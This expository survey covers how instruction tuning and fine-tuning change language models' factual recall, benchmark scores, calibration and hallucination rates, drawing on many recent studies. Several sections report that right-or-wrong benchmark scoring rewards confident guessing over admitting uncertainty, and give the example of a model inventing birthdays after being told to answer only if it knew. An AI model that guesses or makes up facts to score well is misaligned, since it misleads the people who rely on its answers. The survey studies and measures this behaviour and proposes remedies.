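Practice worked less well as an adjustment on harder tests, reducing the gap by only 19% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, and by 33% on difficult competition math. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro down to four options, the number in most of the practice questions, the remaining gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. They suspect better-matched practice would shrink it further, but some of the newer models' advantage on these tests may be real.

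The main pattern also held for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. The gap between older and newer models was smaller than among base models, perhaps because tuning sets usually include some benchmark-style data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that a gap remained because developers of early chat models, such as Vicuna, aimed for high win rates, while later developers also tuned explicitly for benchmarks.

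Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 base and tuned models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training set before ranking the models. Average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. This means two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before this fine-tuning and 88% after it. Much of the models' apparent specialization therefore came from differences in how well they had been prepared for each benchmark.

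Good practice material is hard to find, however. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 examples from one reasoning dataset at a time, and its score on a math test varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative requires only one question with a known answer, which they use to teach the model the format through reinforcement learning. They then train the model on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding each answer that matches the majority of the model's own attempts.

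They gave this practice to a 7-billion-parameter math model and to versions of it that other teams had trained further for reasoning. In published scores, those versions beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the gap almost vanished. One exception was a model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. It kept a consistent lead, so learning from a stronger model seems to have added something that the practice could not.

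Models that practice on test questions might simply learn the answers, so Wang and Heckel also let models practice on half of a test and scored them on the other half. The results were nearly the same. It is harder to tell whether the practice reveals an ability or creates one. Reinforcement learning is itself a strong form of training, so the base model's improved score estimates how well the model could easily learn to perform. People who use a model as released get the version without this practice, so they still benefit from a gain that comes from familiarity with a task.

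### Tests aimed at factual correctness

MMLU mixes factual knowledge with reasoning and skill at choosing among options. Researchers who want to measure factual correctness more directly use other tests.

TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, has 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In the original version, the model writes a response, and judges decide separately whether it is true and whether it is informative. The second judgment is necessary because "I have no comment" counts as true. Many reports use a simpler multiple-choice version. A model can do well on either version while knowing few obscure facts.

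Short-answer tests check whether a model can produce a fact without seeing any options. OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024, contains 4,326 questions, each with one short, undisputed answer. A grading model marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. SimpleQA Verified, a 2025 revision by Google researchers, cuts the set to 1,000 questions and fixes problems such as duplicates and wrong answers in the key.

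The third category can change which model looks better. Imagine two models that each receive 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| Sometimes declines | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 80% |

The first model has the higher accuracy, but more than half of its statements are false. If tuning turned the second model into the first, reporting only accuracy would make the change look like a five-point improvement.

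Long answers need a different method, since one response may contain dozens of facts, some of them wrong. FActScore, introduced in 2023, breaks a response into small claims and checks each against a source. If a biography contains 20 claims and the source supports 15, it scores 75%. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) use a current version in which models both split the response and check the claims. They average the scores over all responses and count a refusal as fully supported, which raises the average for models that refuse often.

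Accuracy scores depend heavily on the topic and the source used to check claims. Becker and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the Tülu 3 data. The tuned model scored 77.2 when writing about a varied set of real-world subjects and 33.3 on biographies. They checked the first set against Google Search results and the second only against each person's Wikipedia page, so a true claim missing from that page could not count as supported. FActScore also does not measure what a response leaves out, so a biography with four safe claims can score 100%.

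### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model graded this way should never admit uncertainty. If its best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns none. Even a random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries. When they asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

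Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Even there, they note, an honest "I don't know" might score lower under the grading guide than a fair response containing made-up facts.

Guessing can also inflate the gain in the invented example. If each question has four options and the model guesses at random on the 30% it doesn't know, it gets a quarter of those right. With the same rates of scorable answers, accuracy rises from 46.5% to 73.6%, a gain of 27.1 points instead of 24.5. The extra points come from lucky guesses in the right format.

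The proposed remedy is to charge for errors. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, with one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a mistake. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point when $t$ is 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points at 0.9. Setting $t$ to zero gives the usual right-or-wrong scoring.

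Some school exams have already used scoring schemes that penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that the instructions state the threshold, so that one model can adapt to different levels of risk, and that established benchmarks adopt the rule. They doubt that a few specialized hallucination tests can offset the many popular benchmarks that reward guessing. Their argument shows which behavior a scoring rule favors, but it doesn't measure how much of models' guessing comes from developers' pursuit of these scores.

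This rule reverses the ranking of the two models in the table. At $t = 0.5$, the model that always answers gets 45 − 55 = −10 points, and the one that sometimes declines gets 40 − 10 = 30. At 0.75, they get −120 and 10. At 0.9, they get −450 and −50. Even the model that sometimes declines loses points at this threshold because only 80% of its answers are right, so it should have declined more often.

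## Factual recall before and after tuning

Instruction tuning could add facts to a model or make stored facts easier or harder to retrieve. Benchmark accuracy alone can't separate these effects, so researchers have varied the amount of tuning, the order of the training data and the way they prompt the model, and some have examined the model's internals. Ordinary tuning data seems to add few facts. Whether tuning makes stored facts harder to retrieve depends a good deal on the model and probably on the kind of fact.

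### The view that tuning teaches format and style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which formats to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and reasoned that, if it were true, a small number of good examples would be enough for tuning.

Zhou and colleagues tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples to produce LIMA. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the others. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of commercial models. They judged LIMA at least as good as GPT-4 in 43% of cases, and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training, in 65%. When the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model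 on up to 16 times as much data of the same kind, ChatGPT's grades for helpfulness stayed level. But adding 30 example conversations to LIMA's training raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45.2% to 76.1%.

LIMA's human evaluation is good evidence that a base model needs few examples to behave like an assistant, but weak evidence about factual correctness, because the judges chose the better response and nobody checked the answers against a key. In one sample conversation, LIMA mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then writes a fictional essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out first, a change the user had not asked for.

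In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) tuned models on responses alone, so the models never saw a request matched with its answer. Human evaluators still accepted 90% of the responses from the tuned Gemma 2 9B models, averaged over three datasets, and rejected nearly all of the untuned model's responses. Evidently, the base model could already connect a request with a suitable answer.

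The benchmark results are less consistent. After ordinary tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with chatbot-written responses, Gemma's MMLU score fell from 69.0% to 65.2%, while its score on OpenbookQA, a science test, rose from 33.8% to 39.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score also fell, and its OpenbookQA score also rose. If tuning simply added or removed knowledge, both scores should have changed in the same direction.

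Critics of the hypothesis have argued that if a model already had the ability to do a task, a little tuning should bring it out, yet on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces part of this dispute to vague terms, since Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". It proposes measuring how long a program someone needs, given the model, to reach a certain level of performance. For two recent models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, the tuned versions needed far shorter programs than the base versions to reach the same strong performance. A base model can therefore have an ability that is hard to bring out, and tuning makes it easier.

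*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that sufficiently good demonstrations may also teach a model behavior it would not have produced by itself. The math model that kept its lead after learning from DeepSeek-R1 may be an example. So the hypothesis describes tuning on a small set of ordinary examples better than it describes tuning in general.

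### Light tuning, full tuning and borrowed phrases

If tuning mostly teaches style, a method that changes the model less should do less harm to its factual recall. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared two methods on Llama 2 and other base models. Full fine-tuning adjusts all or most of a model's weights. LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

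To see what each method changed, researchers gave the base model the text preceding each token in a tuned model's response and checked how highly it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen. After LoRA, the two models mostly agreed, and their differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, so LoRA had mainly taught the model how to start one. After full fine-tuning, the differences were larger and ran through the whole sentence.

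GPT-4 graded the responses, and the lightly tuned models scored higher on factuality. LoRA with 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning with 326,000. A LoRA model trained on general data also did better on medical questions than a model fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical examples.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had four experts mark phrases that were false or unhelpful. About 72% of these phrases appeared in the tuning data. The experts judged that 87% of a sample of such phrases from fully tuned models came from training examples about a similar concept, compared with 13.9% for LoRA models. For example, when asked what causes the northern lights, one model described where to see them, copying from a training example.

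Long training responses seem to cause errors too. A model tuned on LIMA's detailed answers often began correctly, then made up the rest when it lacked relevant knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten those answers and tuned the model again. The retuned model's responses had less depth but scored higher for factuality and helpfulness.

These results are stronger evidence for light tuning and shorter answers than for the paper's broader claim that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge. The main comparisons are between two tuned models, so they don't show how much knowledge either lost relative to its base model. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and a lower rate might have made full fine-tuning less harmful. Some of the matching phrases are probably coincidences, although the much lower figure for LoRA suggests that most are not.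 Ghosh and colleagues did not study preference training, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning on larger datasets might add knowledge.

### Questions before documents

Tuning can also affect how well a model learns new facts. Developers who want to update a model often train it on new documents and then tune it on questions and answers. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this with Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which Llama 2 had mostly not seen. They tested the model on questions about 256 of the films and used articles and questions about other films as practice. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

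| Training before the test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Practice questions and their articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

Tuning on questions after the test articles, the usual order, added only 2.7 points to the smaller model's score and 4.7 to the larger model's. Putting the questions before the articles gave scores about 15 and 16 points higher, respectively, than the usual order. Starting with a round of questions alone raised the smaller model's score further, to 48.1%.

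Jiang and colleagues tested whether the usual order did worse because the model forgot the articles while training on questions. Mixing the test articles back into the question stage barely changed the score, from 30.3% to 30.2%, so forgetting was not the problem. They suggest that articles pack many facts into complicated sentences, and that a model already familiar with questions stores those facts in a form it can use to answer later questions.

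The benefit extended beyond films. When the practice material covered other subjects, the smaller model scored 36.9% with questions first and 23.6% in the usual order. On 93 related questions that people had typed into Google, a questions-first model scored 29.0%, compared with 21.5% for a model trained in the usual order.

The practice questions contained none of the tested facts, yet they increased the number of facts that the models learned from the articles. The format-and-style hypothesis does not explain this benefit. Recent base models whose original training included instruction data may already have some of it. But the models still answered far fewer questions correctly from memory than with the article provided. The heavy training on new articles also reduced the models' older knowledge.

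### A base model that recalled more than its tuned version

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (October 2026), Christophe Khalil and Aya Mourad found that tuning can come with a large loss of recall. The paper describes their entry in a competition to extract facts from open models of up to 32 billion parameters, without searching for information or training the models further. The competition asks for six kinds of fact, including areas, seating capacities, the countries that border a given country, and the city where a person died.

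To choose a model, they asked each candidate for 100 areas, such as the size of a lake, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. They gave the base models unfinished sentences, such as "The area of X is", and tested the tuned models both with these prompts and in their chat format. For each question they drew 8 to 12 answers and scored the most common one. They also recorded a "ceiling", the share of questions for which the correct answer appeared at least once.

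| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Ceiling, base → tuned chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

Gemma 3 27B recalled facts far better than the older Gemma 2 27B before tuning, but slightly worse afterward. Gemma 2's score fell by only 0.08. The tuned Gemma 3 did no better when given the same kind of prompt as the base model, so the chat format did not cause its drop.

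For the competition, Khalil and Mourad gave the base Gemma 3 27B a few completed sentences to continue. They drew between 64 and 256 answers to each question and kept those that recurred often enough. This system scored 0.684. Their best system for the tuned version used a detailed chat prompt with examples, had the model check each candidate answer, and scored 0.568. The base model was ahead on all six kinds of fact, by 0.203 for areas and 0.012 for borders.

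Those two systems differ in their prompts and in how they select answers, as well as in their weights. When Khalil and Mourad kept the base model's system and swapped in the tuned weights, the score fell by 0.085, so the prompts and answer selection account for roughly a quarter of the 0.116 gap. The same swap lowered the score by 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B. The scores also measure more than recall, because nearly 20% of the questions, such as where a living person died, have no correct answer, and a system gets full marks on these for returning nothing.

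### Were the facts forgotten?

Khalil and Mourad conclude from the area test that the tuned Gemma 3 27B "forgot facts it learned". Their main evidence is the ceiling, which fell from 0.95 to 0.69. But a ceiling based on about ten answers can't distinguish a missing fact from an improbable one. If a model gives the correct area 10% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in ten tries is

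$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If tuning cuts the 10% to 2%, that chance falls to about 18%. With 100 tries it would be 87%, so the fact would still be in the model. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers conclude more carefully that such facts become "extremely rare" in the tuned model's output.

Tuning made the model worse at recalling lake areas, and less varied answers can't fully explain the lower ceiling. Tuning often reduces variety, which would lower the ceiling even if the model had lost nothing. But if tuning had only concentrated probability on the answer that was already most likely, the most common answer would have stayed the same, and so would the score of 0.88. Instead, a wrong answer overtook the correct one on at least 29 of the 100 questions. The test doesn't show whether the facts were gone or had become harder to reach. Khalil and Mourad did not try a brief round of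 training on the areas of other lakes, which might settle the question because a quick recovery would mean that the tuned model still held the facts.

They point out a bias in their area test. They tried several wordings for each model and reported the best result, using the same 100 questions to choose the wording and to score the model. This inflates every score, especially for models whose results vary widely with the wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to wording than its base version. If the same is true of Gemma 3, the bias favored the tuned model and the true loss is larger than reported. The small losses are less certain, because a difference of 0.08 on only 100 questions could easily be chance, and Gemma 2's loss disappeared in the full system.

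The name "instruction tax" also suggests a more specific cause than the study can establish. The tuned models had further training after SFT, which can also change recall, as it did in Olmo 3. Khalil and Mourad attribute the loss to the particular tuning run and say that four pairs of models are too few to show how widely the finding applies.

Other comparisons between base and tuned models have mixed results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on how characteristics are distributed in real populations. All the scores were poor, but in every family the tuned model did at least as well overall as its base model. The tuned versions of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek did worse on some individual tasks. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, all but the smallest of six base models outscored their tuned versions on medical calculations when the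 prompt included one worked example. That test depends on arithmetic and reading as well as recall.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look for forgotten facts by examining where a model processes them. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a model on pairs of statements, such as a true and a false one about which country a city is in. They then replaced one piece of the model's internal activity on the false statement with the matching piece from the true one. If this pushed the model's verdict from "false" toward "true", that piece carried relevant knowledge.

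Du and colleagues repeated this at every position and layer to map where the knowledge was. The maps for Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning were nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on every dataset. Results were much the same for a version tuned with SFT alone. They also moved activity from one model to the other. Activity from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but the reverse often failed. Tuning had apparently kept the old internal form of the facts and added new forms.

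This is evidence against wholesale forgetting, but it provides little evidence about whether models retain obscure facts, such as the areas of little-known lakes. The statements were simple and covered familiar facts, and finding where a model handles such facts doesn't measure how many rarer ones it retains after tuning.

In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond when a prompt contradicts a fact they have stored. For example, they told models that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then had them complete a sentence about which sport he plays. They compared base and tuned versions of three small models. The table shows how often each version followed the false statement.

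| Model | Short statement, base | Short statement, tuned | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

When the prompt contained a short false statement, the tuned models relied more on what they had stored, even though instruction tuning might be expected to make them rely more on the prompt. This resistance mostly disappeared when the same falsehood came in a detailed passage with invented supporting evidence.

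The researchers then asked whether tuning had built a new mechanism for settling such conflicts ("rewiring") or changed the strength of an existing one ("gating"). They studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. Of the ten heads that mattered most in each base model, eight or nine were still in the top ten after tuning. When the five heads that most favored the prompt were switched off, the base Gemma followed the false statement 83 percentage points less often. Switching off five random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning gates the mechanism. In Qwen and Gemma, though, the connections between components changed more than the set of important heads did, so "gating" describes what happened to the heads better than what happened to the connections.

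The tuned models could not have relied on these facts if they had lost them. Gemma 3 4B, which shifted the most toward stored facts, belongs to the same generation as the two models that recalled far fewer areas after tuning. The kind of fact may explain the difference. Most of the conflict questions were about which sport an athlete plays, while the competition required exact areas. Recall of country borders, which are also widely known, barely fell in the competition. Tuning may therefore make a model lose more of its rare, precise facts than its common ones, but neither study tested this directly.

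### Exam scores and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found little difference in average scores on multiple-choice exam questions, with 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after preference training. On TruthfulQA, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the tuned model did much better. OpenAI had not checked whether the tuning data contained TruthfulQA questions.

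In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), researchers with access to the base model found that it scored 3 to 5% higher than the released version on medical questions across 14 datasets. Results on general exams can therefore hide a change in one subject.

Accuracy scores can also hide a change in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct. OpenAI found that the base GPT-4 was well calibrated on part of MMLU and that the tuned version was much less so.

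Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the finding beyond multiple-choice questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They had models answer each question many times and grouped the answers that meant the same thing, so "Jupiter" and "It's Jupiter" would count as one answer. They used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Tuned models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

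Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's original training. Suppose a base model gives one answer 70% of the time on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by giving that answer less often, so training to predict text should remove this simple error. This requires the model to be able to predict its own answer before it starts writing, which step-by-step reasoning prevents. Training that rewards something other than predicting text does not push the model to correct the error in the same way.

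*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers keep damaging calibration because they optimize for accuracy and seldom measure confidence. It also cites evidence that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) compares its own method with an earlier one that adds another round of fine-tuning to restore lost calibration.

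Poor calibration may also account for part of the "instruction tax". Khalil and Mourad's competition system treats repetition as a sign that an answer is right. For example, it names a person's city of death only if at least 40% of 128 responses give the same city. They chose new thresholds for each tuned model, which would correct for general overconfidence. But if a tuned model repeats its wrong answers about as often as its right ones, no threshold can separate them, and the system will score lower even when the model still produces the right answers.

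## How learning new facts in fine-tuning causes false answers

Some target responses in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) contain facts that the base model does not know. As the model learns these facts, it can start to give false answers to other questions, including some it used to get right. Lost recall in a finished model could have many causes, but researchers can test this one by varying how many unknown facts they put in the tuning data.

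### Sorting facts into known and unknown

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which facts the base model could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, then used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

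| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Correct with every prompt | Not needed |
| Maybe known | Correct with some prompts | Not needed |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Correct at least once |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct |

The model may know some of the "unknown" facts but recall them very rarely, as with the recall ceilings in the area test of Gemma 3. But with 160 samples per question instead of about ten, the sorting would detect most facts that the model recalls even 2% of the time.

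Models learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. Once the models had learned the unknown facts, their accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number learned. Stopping the training early prevented most of this loss, as did changing the target answer for unknown facts to "I don't know". Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the tuning data, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 points for the kinds that were. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were learning to answer even when they lacked the knowledge.

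### 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment to separate learning how to answer from learning new facts. The questions were about facts such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on highly known facts left out of the tuning data. In this study, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before tuning.

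During the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the withheld facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the withheld facts fell by about 15 points, leveling off once the model had finished learning the unknown facts.

When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, there was no such fall, and accuracy on the withheld facts ended at 95.8%. That run also had half as much data, so the unknown facts were not the only difference. But the amount of data is an unlikely cause, because the fall in the other run began as the model picked up new facts and ended when it had learned them.

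Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, ended at 85 to 86% accuracy with the unknown facts and 95 to 97% without them. Accuracy fell more on facts that a model knew less firmly. In the small model, it dropped from about 64% to 43% on "maybe known" facts. Tuning on known facts alone also reduced the model's recall of weakly known facts, from about 15% to 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that practice on easy facts makes the model worse at retrieving weakly known ones.

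The effect also appears in longer answers. Becker and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on conversations whose factual claims were either all known to the base model or all unknown to it. When the tuned models wrote about a varied set of real subjects, evidence supported 84.7% of the claims from models tuned on known facts and 79.0% from those tuned on unknown facts. Reinforcement learning can teach false facts in a different way. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* that rewarding a correct final answer also reinforces false statements in the reasoning before it. Models' recall of those statements rose by 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements that received no reward.

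### Three explanations and a test

Why should learning that one town is in Greece make a model wrong about a different town? Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations.

The imitated answering explanation is that SFT trains the model to answer every question, whether or not it knows the answer, much as right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing. The model then gives ungrounded answers to other questions too. The limited capacity explanation is that the model has room for only so many facts, so new ones push out old ones. The interference explanation is that the model stores facts about similar things in overlapping ways, so changing one fact disturbs the others.

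If imitation causes the false answers, unknown facts should do the same harm whatever the names in them look like. If limited capacity is the cause, the harm should grow with the number of new facts but still not depend on the names. The harm should depend on the names only if interference is the cause.

The researchers invented places and assigned each one a real country. Some places had realistic names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Every question was about which country a place is in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

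Accuracy on withheld real places fell by 39 points from its peak with a million places that had name-like labels, and by about 4 points with a million random identifiers. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random codes made little difference, so the harm came from the names of the places rather than the answers.

The researchers also made names that fell between invented names and random identifiers by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any tuning, they measured how similar the base model's internal representations of these names were to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts of each type.

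| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on withheld facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces swapped | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece swapped | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against limited capacity, at least at this scale, since a model that can learn a million arbitrary codes with little loss was not short of capacity. The case against imitation is less complete. A model might learn to guess about things that look like place names but not about things that look like database codes, which would produce the same table. However, the representations of real, withheld places such as Milan drifted by about 11% during tuning on name-like places, compared with 5% during tuning on random identifiers, and a habit of guessing would not obviously require that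 drift.

Kaplan and colleagues say that the three explanations can all be true at once. Imitation may still explain some of the harm Gekhman and colleagues saw on unrelated kinds of questions.

### How a new fact changes an old one

The interference explanation has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that the model represents each place $x$ as a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each country $y$ as a vector $u_y$. A matrix $W$ stores the facts, and the score of country $y$ for place $x$ is

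$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The model answers with the country that scores highest. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes $W$, and because every place uses the same $W$, it also changes the scores for Milan:

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta \,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \rangle \,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar{u}$ is the average of the country vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets denote overlap. The middle factor is positive for Greece, so the step raises Greece's score. The last factor determines how much of that increase also applies to Milan. If the keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises 70% as much as Bergadena's. If the overlap is 0.05, it rises only 5% as much.

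A single step rarely changes the answer, because Italy starts well ahead of Greece for Milan. But the disturbances from many new facts add up, and the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the product of the number of new facts and their average squared overlap with Milan. The model forgets the fact when another country overtakes Italy. This explains why the number of new facts mattered so much for name-like places and so little for identifiers. It also fits the larger losses among "maybe known" facts, where the correct answer started with a smaller lead.

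The theory predicts which conditions will do more harm, but not how much harm they will do. Random identifiers caused almost no forgetting, even though their similarity to real cities was 0.45, which is not negligible. The derivation also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that they move.

### Lost facts or lost access

When a model forgets a fact in these experiments, it might have lost the fact or become worse at finding it. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs that the model becomes worse at finding it. They invented people with four attributes each, such as a university and a year of birth, and first taught a model about some of them in an extra round of pretraining, so they knew exactly which facts it had already seen.

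They then tuned it on questions, replacing the known people with unknown ones for one attribute at a time. Accuracy on people the model already knew fell by more than half for that attribute, and by less for the other attributes and for real-world questions. As unknown facts replaced known ones, the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. The harm also spread more easily between questions with similar wording, which may help explain why it reaches kinds of question that weren't in the tuning data.

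Adding a small number of known facts late in training restored attention to the name and recovered much of the lost accuracy, even though the test facts were not among those added. The model must therefore still have stored many of the facts it was getting wrong and, in that case at least, had mostly lost access to them.

Dang and colleagues also found that the mix of known and unknown facts within each kind of question mattered more than the overall share of unknown facts. Even a few training questions about an attribute severely reduced accuracy when all of them concerned unknown people, but when some concerned known people, accuracy declined slowly until the unknown ones dominated.

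Studies disagree about when fine-tuning on new facts makes models lose old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on facts about new individuals. Recall of facts about the old individuals collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. In the study by Kaplan and colleagues, the loss came later and grew in step with learning of the new facts. This may be because half of their training data consisted of known facts of the same kinds, and Zucchet and colleagues found that mixing old facts back in partly prevented the collapse.

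### Training only the attention layers

If learning new facts causes the harm, preventing the model from learning them should also prevent the harm. These language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store much of their knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained one type of layer while keeping the other fixed ("selective freezing"). The table compares this with the other methods they tried on the small model.

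| What they trained | New facts learned | Withheld facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known facts only | None in the data | 95.8% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (a small set of added weights) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

When the researchers trained only the model's attention layers, it learned the format, answering 94.6% of the known training questions correctly, but it learned almost none of the new facts and forgot very little. Among the parts of the model they trained separately, those that let it learn more new facts generally caused it to forget more.

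Training only the feed-forward layers did as much damage as training the whole model. This complicates the explanation based on attention, because it shows that a model can forget without any change to its attention weights. The model's attention to names could still have weakened, though, since attention layers work on the output of feed-forward layers.

The method did not work unchanged on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Training all of their attention weights taught them enough new facts to cause forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the four weight matrices in each attention layer to get the same protection.

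### Self-distillation

Freezing is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts. For that case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. The model that continued training, the student, then learned from all 16,000 facts with this loss:

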